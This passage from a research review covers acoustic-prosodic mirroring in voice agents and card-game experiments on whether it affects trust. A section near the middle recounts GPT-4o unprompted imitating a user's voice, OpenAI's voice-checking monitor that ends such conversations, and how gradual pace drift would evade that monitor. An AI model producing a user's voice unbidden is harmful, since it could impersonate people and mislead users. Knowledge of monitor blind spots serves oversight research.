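This means that a designer has to set mirroring separately for each feature of speech, and needs separate evidence that each setting helps. Lee and colleagues' findings on pitch, for example, don't support matching an angry caller's loudness. An agent that closely copied pace, pitch and loudness at once would also be doing something people don't reliably do. Users might not mind, but we can't tell from studies of ordinary conversation.

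The right amount of matching probably also changes from one turn to the next. Levitan describes work in which people entrained more in turns that continued a topic than in turns likely to start a new one. There, pitch, loudness and voice quality mostly rose and fell together, so entrainment may be more consistent within particular kinds of turn than across whole conversations. Levitan also cites the point that an answer can't have the same prosody as its question unless the speaker means to mock. If a caller asks "Is there a seat on the 6:40?" with a rising pitch, an agent that copied the rise would say "There's a seat on the 6:40?" and sound unsure whether there is one.

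### When moving apart goes with engagement

Pérez, Gálvez and Gravano (2016), in *Disentrainment may be a Positive Thing*, asked whether speakers have to move in the same direction. Using the same game recordings, they compared two measures of synchrony. Both were high when speakers rose and fell together, but when one speaker went up as the other went down, the first was low and the second was high. Only the second measure had significant correlations with positive qualities of the conversation, such as how engaged the speakers seemed.

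*Métricas de mimetización acústico-prosódica en hablantes y su relación con rasgos sociales* (Pérez, 2016), a thesis on the same measures, describes the method. Pérez divided each round into overlapping 16-second windows and averaged each player's pitch, loudness and other features in every window. He then correlated the two players' series, shifting one against the other because a speaker may take several seconds to respond. The score was the correlation furthest from zero. For the second measure he dropped the minus sign, so −0.9 counted the same as 0.9.

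For average pitch, a score of 1 rather than 0 on the first measure was associated with only 0.11 more raters, out of five, judging a player engaged, which was not significant. On the second measure, the difference was a significant 0.83 raters (p = 0.01). Players with high scores on the second measure also seemed less bored. Across nine features and eight social judgements, the first measure gave three significant results out of 72, about what chance would produce, and two of them were in the opposite direction from the one expected. The second measure gave eight significant results. One of them was that players who coordinated more in pace seemed to make it harder for their partner to speak, which is hard to explain.

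Eight results out of 72 is still modest, and Pérez calls the findings preliminary. Some rounds supplied only five windows per player, and with so few points, large positive or negative correlations often arise by chance. The second measure counts all of them as coordination. Levitan and colleagues analyzed the same recordings of the same 13 people in 2012, so neither study can independently confirm the other.

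Recordings from Slovakia give some independent support. In *Relationship between trust and entrainment in speech* (Benus, 2018), one person in each pair described a situation and the other acted on the description. Describers entrained more than their partners, and women entrained more than men overall, but men did no worse at the task. Benus suggests that male describers may have made their speech less like their partners' to mark their authority, and that this can help a pair as much as entraining to build common ground. For example, both people may prefer that the one giving directions stays calm when the other gets flustered.

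If that is right, raising an agent's gain from 0 towards 1 could miss what users respond to. A partner who moves in the opposite direction is still reacting to the other speaker, unlike a static one. Users who prefer a mirroring agent to a static one may like that it sounds like them, or that it responds to them at all. Finding out which would require adding an agent that disentrains.

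## How voice agents are made to mirror, and which ones do

A voice agent may mirror its users because a developer wrote a rule for it, or because it learned from recordings of people who mirror each other. With a rule, the developer decides how closely the agent follows each feature of the user's speech, and can switch the mirroring off. An agent that learned to mirror from recordings has no such setting, and its developers may not know that it mirrors.

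### Mirroring by rule

Levitan, Beňuš and colleagues (2016), in *Implementing acoustic-prosodic entrainment in a conversational avatar*, add one component to an ordinary voice agent. Such an agent turns the user's speech into text, generates a reply and reads it aloud with a synthesiser. Their agent sends each recording to the speech recogniser and, at the same time, to a program that measures pitch, loudness and pace. Measuring takes less time than recognising the words, so the user doesn't wait any longer for an answer. The new component then works out how the reply should sound and passes this to the synthesiser as tags in the text, such as a tag for speech 10 percent faster than usual. If the synthesiser doesn't support a tag, the component can alter the finished audio instead.

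Gálvez and colleagues used this design for the virtual helpers in their card game. Players had to ask for advice in set phrases, such as "¿Amanda, qué carta pido?" ("Amanda, which card should I ask for?"), which made pace easy to measure. That phrase has eight syllables, so a player who says it in 2 seconds speaks at 4.0 syllables per second, and one who says it in 1.67 seconds speaks at 4.8. Only one of 200 recordings the researchers checked contained a hesitation or similar slip. Airline callers hesitate far more often, and every mid-sentence pause lowers the measured pace.

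The agent next compares the measurement with the user's baseline. Gálvez and colleagues used the player's average over the previous game, and had everyone play a short practice game first, with a static helper, to get a baseline for the first real one. The helper then changed its own speech according to the formula

change in the agent's speech = gain × (u − b) / b

where u is the user's current value and b is the user's baseline. The gain sets how much of the user's relative change the agent copies. Gálvez and colleagues used only gains of 1 (full mirroring), 0 (static) and −1 (full disentrainment), but the formula works for any value in between. If the user's baseline is 4.0 syllables per second and they now speak at 4.8, they have sped up by 20 percent. An agent that normally speaks at 5.0 then goes up to 6.0 with a gain of 1, up to 5.5 with a gain of 0.5, and down to 4.0 with a gain of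 −1.

The formula produces synchrony but not convergence. Even with a gain of 1, the agent in the example starts 1.0 syllables per second faster than the user and ends 1.2 faster. An agent needs a gain above 1 to close in on a faster user who is speeding up, and the airline agent that did so had a gain of about 1.3.

The formula also responds only to changes in a player's pace. If a player sped up to 4.8 and stayed there for a whole game, their baseline for the next game would be 4.8, and the helper would return to its usual 5.0. A player who never varied their pace would hear no difference between a mirroring helper and a static one. Gálvez and colleagues therefore analysed both the helper's setting and how much adaptation players heard on each turn.

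The last step before synthesis is to limit how much the voice changes, so that it doesn't sound distorted. Gálvez and colleagues chose the limits by ear: 25 percent up or down for pace, 10 percent for pitch and 5 percent for loudness. If a player sped up by 35 percent, from 4.0 to 5.4 syllables per second, the helper would speed up by only 25 percent, from 5 to 6.25. Players stayed within the limits in about 91 percent of turns for pace, 92 percent for loudness and 84 percent for pitch, so the helper couldn't fully mirror pitch in roughly one turn in six. The loudness limit is less strict than it looks, because 5 percent of a 60-decibel voice is 3 decibels, which doubles the power of the sound.

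An agent can also copy the user's value instead of the change. Levitan and colleagues did this for pace and loudness in their English version, so if a user spoke at 4.8 syllables per second, the agent did too. They first worked out which values sounded normal, and if the user went outside that range, the agent used the nearest normal value. A whispering user would therefore hear a quiet but audible agent. This method gives proximity, but it suits pitch badly because men's and women's voices differ so much in pitch. The Spanish and Slovak versions copied relative changes in pace, and players there did not favour the mirroring agent as players of the English version did.

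A third design adapts gradually. In *Studying Mutual Phonetic Influence with a Web-Based Spoken Dialogue System*, Raveh, Steiner and colleagues (2018) built an agent that adapts its pronunciation, for example of the long "ä" in the German word *Gerät* (device), which some speakers pronounce like a long "e". The agent stores the user's recent pronunciations and moves part of the way towards them at each update. The developer sets how many examples it stores, how much weight they get and how far the agent may move in total. In a replay of recordings from an earlier experiment, the agent switched to the user's vowel only after it had received enough examples. One odd pronunciation, or a cough misidentified as a vowel, would have little effect.

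The same idea would work for pace. The table compares the three designs for an agent that normally speaks at 5.0 syllables per second and a user whose baseline is 4.0. The gradual agent moves 30 percent of the way towards the user's latest value each time.

| Exchange | User | Agent that copies the value | Agent that copies the change (gain 1) | Agent that adapts gradually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
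| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.7 |

In the second exchange, one of these agents speaks 1.3 syllables per second faster than another, and the gradual one hardly reacts when the user speeds up. Yet a company could truthfully say that any of them "adapts to the caller's pace".

### How closely synthesisers follow instructions

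The voice that users hear can differ from the one the formula specifies. Levitan and colleagues compared the pace they requested with the pace they got from three synthesisers and found correlations above 0.70. For loudness, which they tested on only one synthesiser, the correlation was above 0.90. But a correlation doesn't show whether the changes are the right size. A synthesiser that made half of every requested change would have a correlation of 1 but would reduce a gain of 1 to 0.5.

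Gálvez and colleagues also checked the size of the changes by generating 11,978 recordings and measuring them the same way they measured players' speech. Their synthesiser matched its pitch targets almost exactly and its loudness targets quite closely, but was less accurate on pace. The commercial Spanish voices they tried were no better.

Changing one feature of a voice can also change another. Levitan and colleagues found that changing the pace of finished audio could shift its pitch by tens of hertz, while changing the pace with tags shifted pitch by less than 10 hertz. Changing the pitch with tags altered loudness by up to 3 decibels. An experimenter who means to mirror only pace may therefore also change the agent's pitch, and needs to measure the output to find out.

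### Synthesis that uses the caller's audio

Newer synthesisers use neural networks to predict the pitch and length of each speech sound from the text, and a developer can adjust these predictions before the network produces any audio. Tan, Kargas and colleagues (2022), most of them at Amazon, did this in *Analysis and Utilization of Entrainment on Acoustic and Emotion Features*. They had two professional speakers perform 250 scripted dialogues. In 59 percent of comparisons, neighbouring turns were closer in average pitch than turns further apart, and in 58 percent they were closer in pace. They found almost no convergence or synchrony in pitch or pace, so they based their rule for adjusting the predictions on proximity between neighbouring turns.

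Their agent measures how unusual the user's last turn was for that user, in standard deviations, and makes its reply equally unusual for its own voice. Suppose a user averages 4.0 syllables per second with a standard deviation of 0.4, and now speaks at 4.8, which is two standard deviations above average. An agent that averages 5.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3 then replies at 5.6. The percentage formula with a gain of 1 would have given 6.0. The system scales all the predicted values by the same factor, between 0.7 and 1.3, so the reply keeps the melody that suits its words. The network makes the voice sound more natural, but people wrote the mirroring rule.

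To test it, Tan and colleagues played listeners a recorded line from the user followed by two versions of the agent's reply, and asked which was more appropriate and natural. Across 3,500 judgements, the adapted version was ahead by 2.9 percent (p = 0.06). This small advantage counts as significant only because they set the threshold at 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05. The listeners were also judging somebody else's conversation and had nothing to lose if the agent was wrong, so their answers measure how natural it sounded, not whether they trusted it.

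A second system matched emotion. It scored the user's last turn on nine scales, including anger, stress and happiness, then set the reply's emotion by averaging those scores with the ones that suited the reply's text. Listeners showed no significant preference between these replies and unadapted ones (p = 0.66). Tan and colleagues suggest that emotional exchanges follow more complex patterns than entrainment. Averaging would make an agent sound partly angry when replying to an angry caller, which few callers would find appropriate.

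In *PRISM*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the caller's voice to decide both what the agent says and how it says it. Their system measures pace, pauses, energy and filler words such as "um", and a separate model labels the emotion. A language model turns the results into a short text description, and a second language model uses this and the transcript to write the reply. The synthesiser then voices the reply using both the emotion it calls for and the original measurements.

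Only some of the system's rules mirror the user. It adds pauses to its replies when the user pauses often, but it answers a user who sounds unsure in a gentler, flatter voice, whether or not the user's own voice was flat. It estimates how confident users are with a formula that gives 55 percent of the weight to speed, 25 percent to an absence of pauses and 20 percent to an absence of fillers, so a panicking caller who talks very fast without pausing would count as highly confident. Zhang and colleagues had three specialists in empathetic dialogue rate 100 samples. The system scored about as well as or better than two leading speech models on most qualities, including how well its prosody fit. As in Amazon's test, the raters did not take part in the conversations they rated.

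### Habits that models pick up untaught

Speech-to-speech models take in audio and produce audio without a separate text-to-speech stage. Developers train them largely to predict how recorded speech continues. If the people in the recordings drift towards each other's pace, a model that predicts them well will do so too, even though nobody asked for mirroring or set how strong it should be. A model that reproduced people faithfully would mirror its users weakly and unevenly, since people match each other's pace only slightly and don't match all features of speech together. Actual models may or may not be faithful in this respect.

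Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025) show in *ProsodyLM* that a model can learn a good deal about prosody without being taught it explicitly. They trained a language model on about 30,000 hours of audiobooks, converting each sentence into its text followed by values for the length, pitch and energy of each word. The model learned to stress a corrected word ("No, I said Isabella *pushed* the chair") and to slow down when a character repeated something that another had misheard. Models they trained on the same audiobooks with other speech encodings learned much less. Two companies could therefore train on the same recordings and produce agents that respond differently to a user's voice.

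One of their tests comes close to measuring mirroring. They gave the model a line by Tom in one style and a line by Mary in another, then had it speak the next line for each. The model kept the two voices about 48 hertz apart on average when the first two lines differed in pitch, whereas a model that had learned to converge should have brought them closer together. It also preserved differences in pace, though not in loudness. This makes sense for a model trained on audiobooks, because a narrator who plays both Tom and Mary tries to keep them distinct. A model trained on telephone calls might instead learn to make the voices converge.

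Text models converge on the language of the people they talk to. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had 16 models take over one side of existing dialogues from films, radio interviews and everyday conversation. The researchers compared each reply with the previous speaker's turn and with what the human had originally said at that point. In 38 of 48 combinations of model and dataset, the models reused significantly more of the previous speaker's words than the humans had. In 30 of the 48, they matched the length of the previous turn more closely than the humans had. The models had learned to predict text without being given the goal of sounding like a partner.

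Models trained to follow instructions generally converged less than models trained only to predict text, although they repeated more names. Commercial voice agents go through similar training, so the recordings a company starts from don't alone determine how much its agent will mirror. But Blevins and colleagues measured only words, and in human conversation, entrainment on words doesn't reliably predict entrainment on prosody.

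Rabin, Elyoseph and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI voices follow social nuances?*, tested whether commercial voices share another human habit, slowing down to be polite. They had 11 Google voices and 11 OpenAI voices read the same 105-word text ten times "politely and formally" and ten times "casually and informally". All 22 were slower on average when polite, and the difference was significant for all of Google's voices and eight of OpenAI's. One Google voice, Charon, slowed from about 4.7 syllables per second when casual to 3.2 when polite, so it took 48 percent longer. People given the same instructions in an earlier study took only 6 percent longer.

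Rabin and colleagues think the voices learned the link between politeness and pace from human speech, and that it is unlikely anyone programmed them to slow down. If so, the voices exaggerated what they learned, as the text models did with convergence. But the voices were reading a script and could not hear a user, so they were not mirroring anyone. They had been told to be both polite and formal, and either might have slowed them down. Developers who set an agent's tone may therefore change its pace without meaning to. An airline that tells its agent to be polite and formal may get one that speaks slowly to a customer who is rushing to the airport.

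### When GPT-4o used its user's voice

In 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o, a speech-to-speech model. During testing, the model on rare occasions began to speak in a voice like the user's without being asked to, according to the company's safety report, the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). The news site The Decoder describes a recording in which the model shouts "No!" and then continues in a voice similar to the user's.

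The system card suggests how this could happen. OpenAI sets the model's voice by putting a short sample of it in the instructions before a conversation, and the model copies the sample. The audio that the model is continuing also contains the user's voice, so the model could copy that by mistake. A model trained to continue conversations might also produce the user's next turn as well as its own.

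OpenAI gave the model further training in which the ideal reply always used the voice in the sample, and limited it to preset voices made with actors. It also built a separate program that checks the voice while the model is speaking and, if the voice is wrong, blocks the audio and ends the conversation. In OpenAI's internal tests, this program caught every meaningful departure from the preset voice. About 4 percent of its alarms in English were false, and 5 percent in other languages. The model still used the wrong voice sometimes, but users should no longer have heard much of it.

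The incident was involuntary voice cloning, not mirroring, but it shows that features of a user's speech can carry over into a model's output unintentionally. OpenAI noticed because a sudden change of speaker is startling. It would be much harder to notice an agent that kept its own voice but gradually took on the user's pace, and a program that checks only who seems to be speaking would not block it.

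### What current products do

Companies use "adaptive" to describe at least three abilities. An agent may change how it speaks when the user asks, when the developer has instructed it to, or on its own in response to how the user sounds. Only the third can be mirroring, though it may also result from a developer's instruction.

ChatGPT has the first ability. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to* that the version OpenAI released in July slows down on request and acknowledges users while they are still speaking. Users who ask for slower speech get it however fast they are talking. They also know why the agent has changed, whereas people may not know this when an agent quietly mirrors their voice.

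OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, from September 2026, also advertises custom voices, better instruction following and more developer control over how agents speak. The underlying model is full-duplex, which means it can listen and speak at the same time, so in principle it could adjust in the middle of a sentence. Google's voices also follow instructions about style, as Rabin and colleagues' test shows. An airline could tell such an agent to match the caller's pace, but that instruction doesn't specify how strongly the agent should adjust or how far it may go. The airline would have to measure the agent's speech to find out.

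PolyAI, which makes agents for call centres, says that its agents react to callers automatically. In *How tone-shifting tech is improving employee and customer experiences*, Mrkšić (2025), the company's chief executive, says that people build trust by matching each other's tone, pace, pitch and energy. But when PolyAI's agents detect frustration, he writes, they "won't match a customer's irritated tone" and instead become more empathetic and focus on solutions. The agents are therefore described as avoiding mirroring in the calls where trust is most at risk. Mrkšić gives no figures for how much the agents' pace, pitch or loudness changes, or for how callers respond.

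Amazon's researchers have published the most explicit mirroring rule of any of these companies, along with a listening test. But Tan and colleagues present the work as an experiment, and the test used prepared recordings of two-turn exchanges, so it isn't evidence that the Alexa people use at home speaks faster when they do.

Dessa, which the payments company Block unveiled in October 2026, is the most likely of these systems to mirror people without being designed to. According to *Dessa*, Block's page introducing the model, it learned only from recordings of human conversation, with no text. If imitating conversation can lead to mirroring, it should do so in Dessa. The model listens while it talks, laughs mid-sentence and chooses its own voice and personality. Block doesn't say that Dessa mirrors people, and it publishes recordings instead of measurements. Croucher (2026), in *The robotic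 voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone*, notes that Dessa is a research preview and that the demonstrations are hand-picked.

Block reports that Dessa gets louder when someone asks it to speak up, and adds, "Nobody taught it that." The model may have simply understood the request, or it may have been copying the speaker's loudness, since people who ask others to speak up often raise their own voices. Making the same request once in a whisper and once in a shout could show which it was.

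## Experiments on whose advice people follow

An experiment on mirroring and trust needs two agents that differ only in how they adapt their voices, and people who have to rely on one or the other. Speech scientists in New York, Buenos Aires and Slovakia have run such experiments since the mid-2010s, mostly using a card game. The US Air Force partly funded the work. In most versions, people showed no clear preference. In some they trusted the agent that mirrored them, as the researchers had expected, and in others they preferred an agent whose speech became less like theirs.

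### How the card game measures trust

Levitan designed GoFishWithHelpers, a version of the children's card game Go Fish played against a computer. In Go Fish, players try to collect all four cards of a rank by asking an opponent for them, and have to "go fish", or draw from the deck, if the opponent has none. In Levitan's version, on each of the 15 turns in a game, players ask one of two on-screen helpers, aloud and by name, which rank to request, and have to follow the advice. They gain 10 points for every card they get and 100 for a complete set, and lose 50 when they go fish. In Argentina, Gálvez and colleagues also paid players for their points, so a top scorer could earn about twice the basic rate of $4.50 an hour.

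The two helpers give equally good advice. The program keeps a running score for each, adding 1 to 3 for advice that wins cards and 5 for advice that completes a set, and subtracting 15 for advice that leads to going fish. When a player asks for advice, the program picks whichever option brings that helper's score closest to zero. A helper with a score of 9 will therefore give bad advice if it can, because −6 is closer to zero than 10. The computer gets a new hand after every turn, so players can't work out what it holds.

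Players didn't know that the two helpers were equally good. Levitan and colleagues told their English-speaking players that one helper would give bad advice more often, and added, "Your role in this game is to decide who to trust." The Argentine players were told that one helper ran on a more advanced algorithm, and that they would earn more points if they found out which. The voices were one of the few differences players could find between the helpers. Because players were trying to identify the better helper, the number of times they asked each one measures how far they trusted its ability.

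This makes the game good at detecting small effects of voice, but it probably exaggerates how much voice matters elsewhere. An airline's customers can usually tell after a few calls whether its agent books the right flights. Even in the card game, where players couldn't judge quality from the results, they reacted more to bad advice than to any aspect of how the agents spoke.

### The first results in English, Spanish and Slovak

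Levitan and colleagues tried the game in three languages in 2016, with different designs:

| Language | Players | What the mirroring helper copied | What the other helper did | Result for the mirroring helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19 | The player's pace and loudness | Varied both at random | Players asked it more (p < 0.001) |
| Spanish | 14 | Changes in pace | Disentrained | Players asked it slightly less (p < 0.1) |
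| Spanish | 12 | Changes in pace | Stayed static | No significant difference |
| Slovak | 10 | Changes in pace | Disentrained | Players asked it less (p < 0.05) |
| Slovak | 10 | Changes in pace | Stayed static | No significant difference |

The English result best supports mirroring. Players also tended to like the mirroring voice better (p = 0.053) and were less likely to call it annoying (p = 0.002). But the other helper changed its pace and loudness at random from one turn to the next, which may well have been annoying. Players may therefore have been avoiding that helper without being drawn to the mirroring one. The Spanish and Slovak players compared the mirroring voice with a steady one, and they showed no preference for mirroring.

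A fairer experiment would compare a mirroring helper with one that replays the changes the first helper made for a different player. Both helpers would then vary equally, but only the first would be responding to the person it was talking to.

Levitan and colleagues suggest that the mismatch could be due to which features the helpers copied, how the other helper behaved, or the helpers' gender, since the English voices were male and the rest female. The pilots also differed in whether the helper copied values or changes, and with so many differences at once, they can't show which mattered. Levitan and colleagues find it somewhat encouraging that the Spanish and Slovak results, which came from identical designs, agreed. However, only 24 people took part in the two comparisons that went against mirroring.

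In a later essay, Levitan acknowledged that no study had suggested people match each other exactly. If the English players did prefer mirroring, they preferred a stronger form than people use in ordinary conversation.

Later researchers have sometimes described these results more favourably. In *What makes a conversational agent sound trustworthy?*, Yu and Sarah Ita Levitan (not Rivka Levitan, who designed the game) cite the three pilots as showing a positive association in English "but not in Slovak or Spanish". That is accurate, but it omits that Spanish and Slovak players leaned towards the helper that did the opposite of mirroring.

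### Four sessions in Buenos Aires

Gálvez and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, with 98 native speakers of Argentine Spanish, in four sessions between December 2015 and November 2017. In each session, about half of the players chose between an adapting helper and a static one. The others chose between the same adapting helper and one that did the opposite on every feature. They call this second arrangement the "mirrored format", but "opposed-pair format" is a clearer name because "mirrored" could be confused with mirroring a user.

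After each session, the researchers looked at the results and decided what to test next. The table shows how often players chose the helper under test. Players with no preference would choose it about half the time.

| Session | What the helper under test did | Choices over its opposite | Choices over a static helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mirrored pace | 173 of 345 (50.1%) | 142 of 330 (43.0%) |
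| 2 | Mirrored pace, pitch and loudness | 180 of 315 (57.1%) | 193 of 405 (47.7%) |
| 3 | Mirrored pitch and loudness | 204 of 390 (52.3%) | 214 of 420 (51.0%) |
| 4 | Mirrored pitch and loudness, disentrained on pace | 156 of 330 (47.3%) | 186 of 405 (45.9%) |

Only two of the eight results differ significantly from an even split, and they point in opposite directions. In session 2, players preferred a helper that mirrored all three features of their speech to one that shifted all three away from theirs (p ≈ 0.01). In session 1, they preferred a static helper to one that mirrored their pace. Gálvez and colleagues report p < 0.01 for the session 1 result, but the exact test they name gives about 0.013.

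Across the first three sessions, players chose the mirroring helper over the static one in 549 of 1,155 choices (47.5 percent). They chose it over its opposite in 557 of 1,050 (53.0 percent). Gálvez and colleagues don't report these totals, and neither differs significantly from half, even if every choice counts as independent. If there is a pattern, players slightly preferred a steady voice to a mirroring one, and a mirroring voice to one that moved away from them. That would explain why the mirroring helper did well in English, where the alternative was the least steady of all.

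Session 4 is especially informative because it was the only time Gálvez and colleagues used their earlier findings to try to build a more trusted helper. Mirroring pace had seemed to do harm in session 1, so the new helper shifted its pace away from the player's. It mirrored pitch and loudness because that combination had seemed to help. If the earlier results had been real and general, this helper should have done well, but players chose it less than half the time in both formats. The test was imperfect, because by then there were signs that mirroring pitch put players off. Gálvez and colleagues kept pitch mirroring only because pitch and loudness tend to rise together in human speech.

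#### Two readings of what may be the same data

Session 1 seems to be a reanalysis of the 2016 Spanish pilot. Both had 14 players in one format and 12 in the other, used helpers called Amanda and Eugenia, and mirrored only speaking pace. If so, the two reports shouldn't count as separate evidence.

The conclusion also changed with the analysis. In 2016, the mirroring helper did slightly worse than a disentraining helper and no differently from a static one. In 2020, it did no differently from the disentraining helper and worse than the static one. The main change was that Gálvez and colleagues left out 33 of the 78 games in the 2020 analysis. Since the effect moved from one comparison to the other when the researchers changed which games they counted, it is probably not very strong in either.

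#### The games they left out

Across all four sessions, Gálvez and colleagues excluded 98 of the 294 games, 93 because the player switched helpers fewer than three times and 5 because the player switched 12 times or more. They justify this by comparing the game to a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, where a sensible gambler tries several machines and then sticks with the one that seems best. A player who never tries the second helper, or who keeps alternating, may not have understood the task.

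But players who had already made up their minds would also stop switching. The rule excluding games with few switches removed 12 first games, 37 second games and 44 of the 98 players' third games, 93 in all. Gálvez and colleagues note that some players may have treated each game as a continuation of the last. A player who decided in the first game that Amanda was smarter, and then asked only Amanda, would drop out of the analysis when their trust was strongest.

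Gálvez and colleagues reply that their results hold under looser exclusion rules, such as excluding only games with no switches or with 13 or more. That still leaves out 49 games in which the player asked the same helper 15 times in a row, and the researchers don't report which helper it was. Counting all 15 choices separately would give too much weight to players who never switched. The researchers could have kept every player by scoring each one once, based on the helper that player asked most often.

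### Opposite effects of loudness and pitch

A mirroring helper sounds static to a player whose voice doesn't vary, so Gálvez and colleagues also analysed each turn. They checked whether players were more likely to return to a helper on the next turn if its voice had just shifted more in response to theirs. They controlled for the result of the advice, the player's gender, the helper's identity, and how far along the game was.

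For the pooled analysis, they combined the four sessions in which players chose between an adapting helper and a static one. It covers 1,456 turns by 45 players:

| Change from one turn to the next | Effect on the chance of keeping the helper |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation more loudness mirroring | About 3.5 points higher (p < 0.05) |
| One standard deviation more pitch mirroring | About 2.8 points lower (p < 0.1) |
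| One standard deviation more pace mirroring | About 1.5 points lower (not significant) |
| Advice that led to going fish | About 16 points lower (p < 0.01) |

Gálvez and colleagues call the effects of loudness and pitch "far from negligible" because they are about a fifth as large as the effect of bad advice. If the two effects are real, they would partly cancel out in a helper that mirrored both, which could explain why the choice counts were so even. If so, a company would do better to mirror only loudness. But the result for pitch passes only a lenient threshold, and no session tested a helper that mirrored loudness alone.

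The estimated effect for loudness also varied between sessions, from 7 points in session 2 to 5 points in session 3 and slightly below zero in session 4, when the helper was disentraining on pace at the same time. Gálvez and colleagues conclude that the effect of adapting one feature depends on how the helper adapts the others. They may be right, but a chance finding would also tend to disappear when tested again.

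The published coefficients imply that a one-standard-deviation change in loudness was only about 1.4 percent, or less than 1 decibel for a 60-decibel voice. Most people can barely hear such a difference even when listening for it. It may still influence them without their noticing, as the perception-behaviour link would predict, but an effect of this size from such a faint cue needs strong evidence.

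It is also hard to tell whether mirroring caused players to stay with a helper. Gálvez and colleagues assigned the helpers' settings at random, but how much mirroring a player heard also depended on how much that player's own voice varied. Suppose players get louder when they are excited, and excited players tend to stay with whichever helper they have just asked. The analysis would record a lot of loudness mirroring when a player made a loud request to the mirroring helper and stayed, but none when a player did the same with the static helper. Mirroring would then seem to make players stay even if they paid no attention to it. To rule this out, the analysis would also need to include how loudly players had spoken to the static helper.

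### Slovak women and the disentraining owl

*Prosodic entrainment and trust in human-computer interaction* (Beňuš, Trnka and colleagues, 2018) used a more varied conversation than asking for cards in set phrases. In its game, 32 Slovak speakers each played a young wizard who, accompanied by two owl-like advisers, has to find a device that will protect a school of magic. At each of up to 37 decisions, an adviser asked a question, the player answered in their own words, and the two advisers then recommended different things. One adviser mirrored the player's pace, pitch and loudness, while the other shifted away from the player's speech on all three. To get a baseline for each player's voice, the researchers had the player swear an oath, finish some proverbs and answer easy questions.

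In pilot tests, players' voices varied so little that the advisers sounded almost the same. Beňuš and colleagues therefore boosted the adaptation, proportionally more for small changes than for large ones. If a player's voice changed by 1 to 3 percent, the advisers' voices changed by 7 percent, and if it changed by 7 to 10 percent, theirs changed by 15 percent. If the boost applied equally to all features, as the description suggests, the advisers' pitch could go well beyond the 10 percent limit that Gálvez and colleagues had set.

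Players followed the disentraining adviser more often, mainly because the women did. Men had no strong preference. The women also said they liked the disentraining adviser more and that it gave better advice, although they did not prefer its voice. Since the voices were almost the only difference between the two advisers, the women may not have known what had influenced them.

The very low p-value for the overall preference (0.001) probably results from a statistical mistake. Beňuš and colleagues scored each player on how often they followed each of the two advisers. They report 60 degrees of freedom, so they seem to have analysed these scores as 64 separate observations. But someone who followed the mirroring adviser on 15 of 37 decisions must have followed the other one on 22, so the second score adds no information. The evidence for a difference between women and men is sounder, because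 they tested it using one score per person and it remained significant (p = 0.017), though it comes from just 18 women and 14 men.

Without a static adviser, the experiment also can't show whether women were drawn to disentrainment or put off by mirroring. The boost makes it plausible that mirroring put them off, because an adviser that gets 7 percent faster when the player gets 2 percent faster is overshooting, and accommodation theory predicts that listeners will dislike that. The theory less easily explains why an adviser that overshot by the same amount in the other direction would do better.

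Beňuš and colleagues offer several explanations. The owls may have seemed too inhuman for players to form a relationship with them, and the voices of other characters may have interfered. Slovaks may also generally entrain less than English speakers. The preference for disentrainment was weaker when the researchers gave later decisions more weight, so they speculate that it is an early, automatic reaction that weakens as people get to know an adviser. At the last decision, where a wrong choice could kill the wizard, 14 of the 24 players who got that far followed the mirroring adviser, which the researchers acknowledge is close to an even split.

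### Opponents, statements and robots

In *Testing the effects of acoustic/prosodic entrainment on user behavior*, Gauder, Reartes and colleagues (2018) thought the card game might explain why disentrainment sometimes did well. Players only asked for advice, and helpers only gave it. Since answers normally sound different from requests, a helper whose answers mirrored the sound of the player's requests might seem slightly odd.

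*Estudio del efecto de la mimetización acústico-prosódica en la interacción* (Gauder and Reartes, 2017) describes an experiment in which people played the board game Guess Who? against a computer. The two players take turns asking yes-or-no questions to identify a hidden character, so the computer could adapt its questions to the player's questions and its answers to the player's answers. A hidden person interpreted what the player said, so speech recognition errors couldn't affect the result. In each of three rounds, players faced one opponent that mirrored their way of speaking and one that shifted away from it, and then chose which to play again for a cash bonus. Players only got the bonus if they won, so they had a reason to pick the opponent they thought was worse at the game.

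This measure is clever because players who merely liked an opponent's voice had no reason to call that opponent skilful. Gauder and Reartes found that players tended to treat disentraining opponents as more competent. If the mismatch between requests and answers had caused the earlier results, this tendency should have disappeared. But they describe it only as a tendency, and Gauder and colleagues call the study a pilot. In the final report on the Air Force project, Benus lists the effect more confidently among the benefits of disentrainment.

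According to the same report, both Slovak and Argentine players of the card game trusted the mirroring helper more when the helpers adapted pace, pitch and loudness together. The Argentine result looks like session 2 of the Buenos Aires study, where the mirroring helper beat its opposite but not a static helper. Benus cites a paper in preparation and gives no figures for the Slovak players. If they did prefer mirroring, then Slovaks favoured it in a card game and Slovak women went against it in an adventure game, with the same three features adapted in both. Language and culture can't explain that difference, but the boost might.

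*Prosodic Facilitation and Interference While Judging on the Veracity of Synthesized Statements* (Gálvez, Beňuš and colleagues, 2017) measured belief instead of choice. People listened to statements in a synthetic voice that varied in pitch, loudness and pace, and said whether each statement was true or false. According to a project summary by the Slovak Academy of Sciences (2018), the variation didn't change which statements people believed, but it did change how long they took to answer. When the voice was higher or louder, they were slower to call a statement true and quicker to call it untrue.

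The voice didn't respond to the listener, so this wasn't a test of mirroring. Benus reports that similarity between a listener's own speech and the voice seemed to make the judgements easier. But the researchers checked this afterwards and could not randomly assign people to have a voice like the computer's. At most, the result applies to a fixed voice that happens to resemble the listener's.

The researchers also ran a pilot of the card game that replaced the on-screen helpers with Nao robots, which are humanoid and about knee-high. They found no significant link between how a robot adapted its voice and how much people trusted it, but more agreeable people and those more open to new experiences tended to favour the disentraining robot. More open players also favoured the disentraining adviser in the wizard game. This is one of the few findings that appeared in two tasks, but personality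 tests measure several traits, which makes it more likely that one would match by chance.

### A small replication and newer voices

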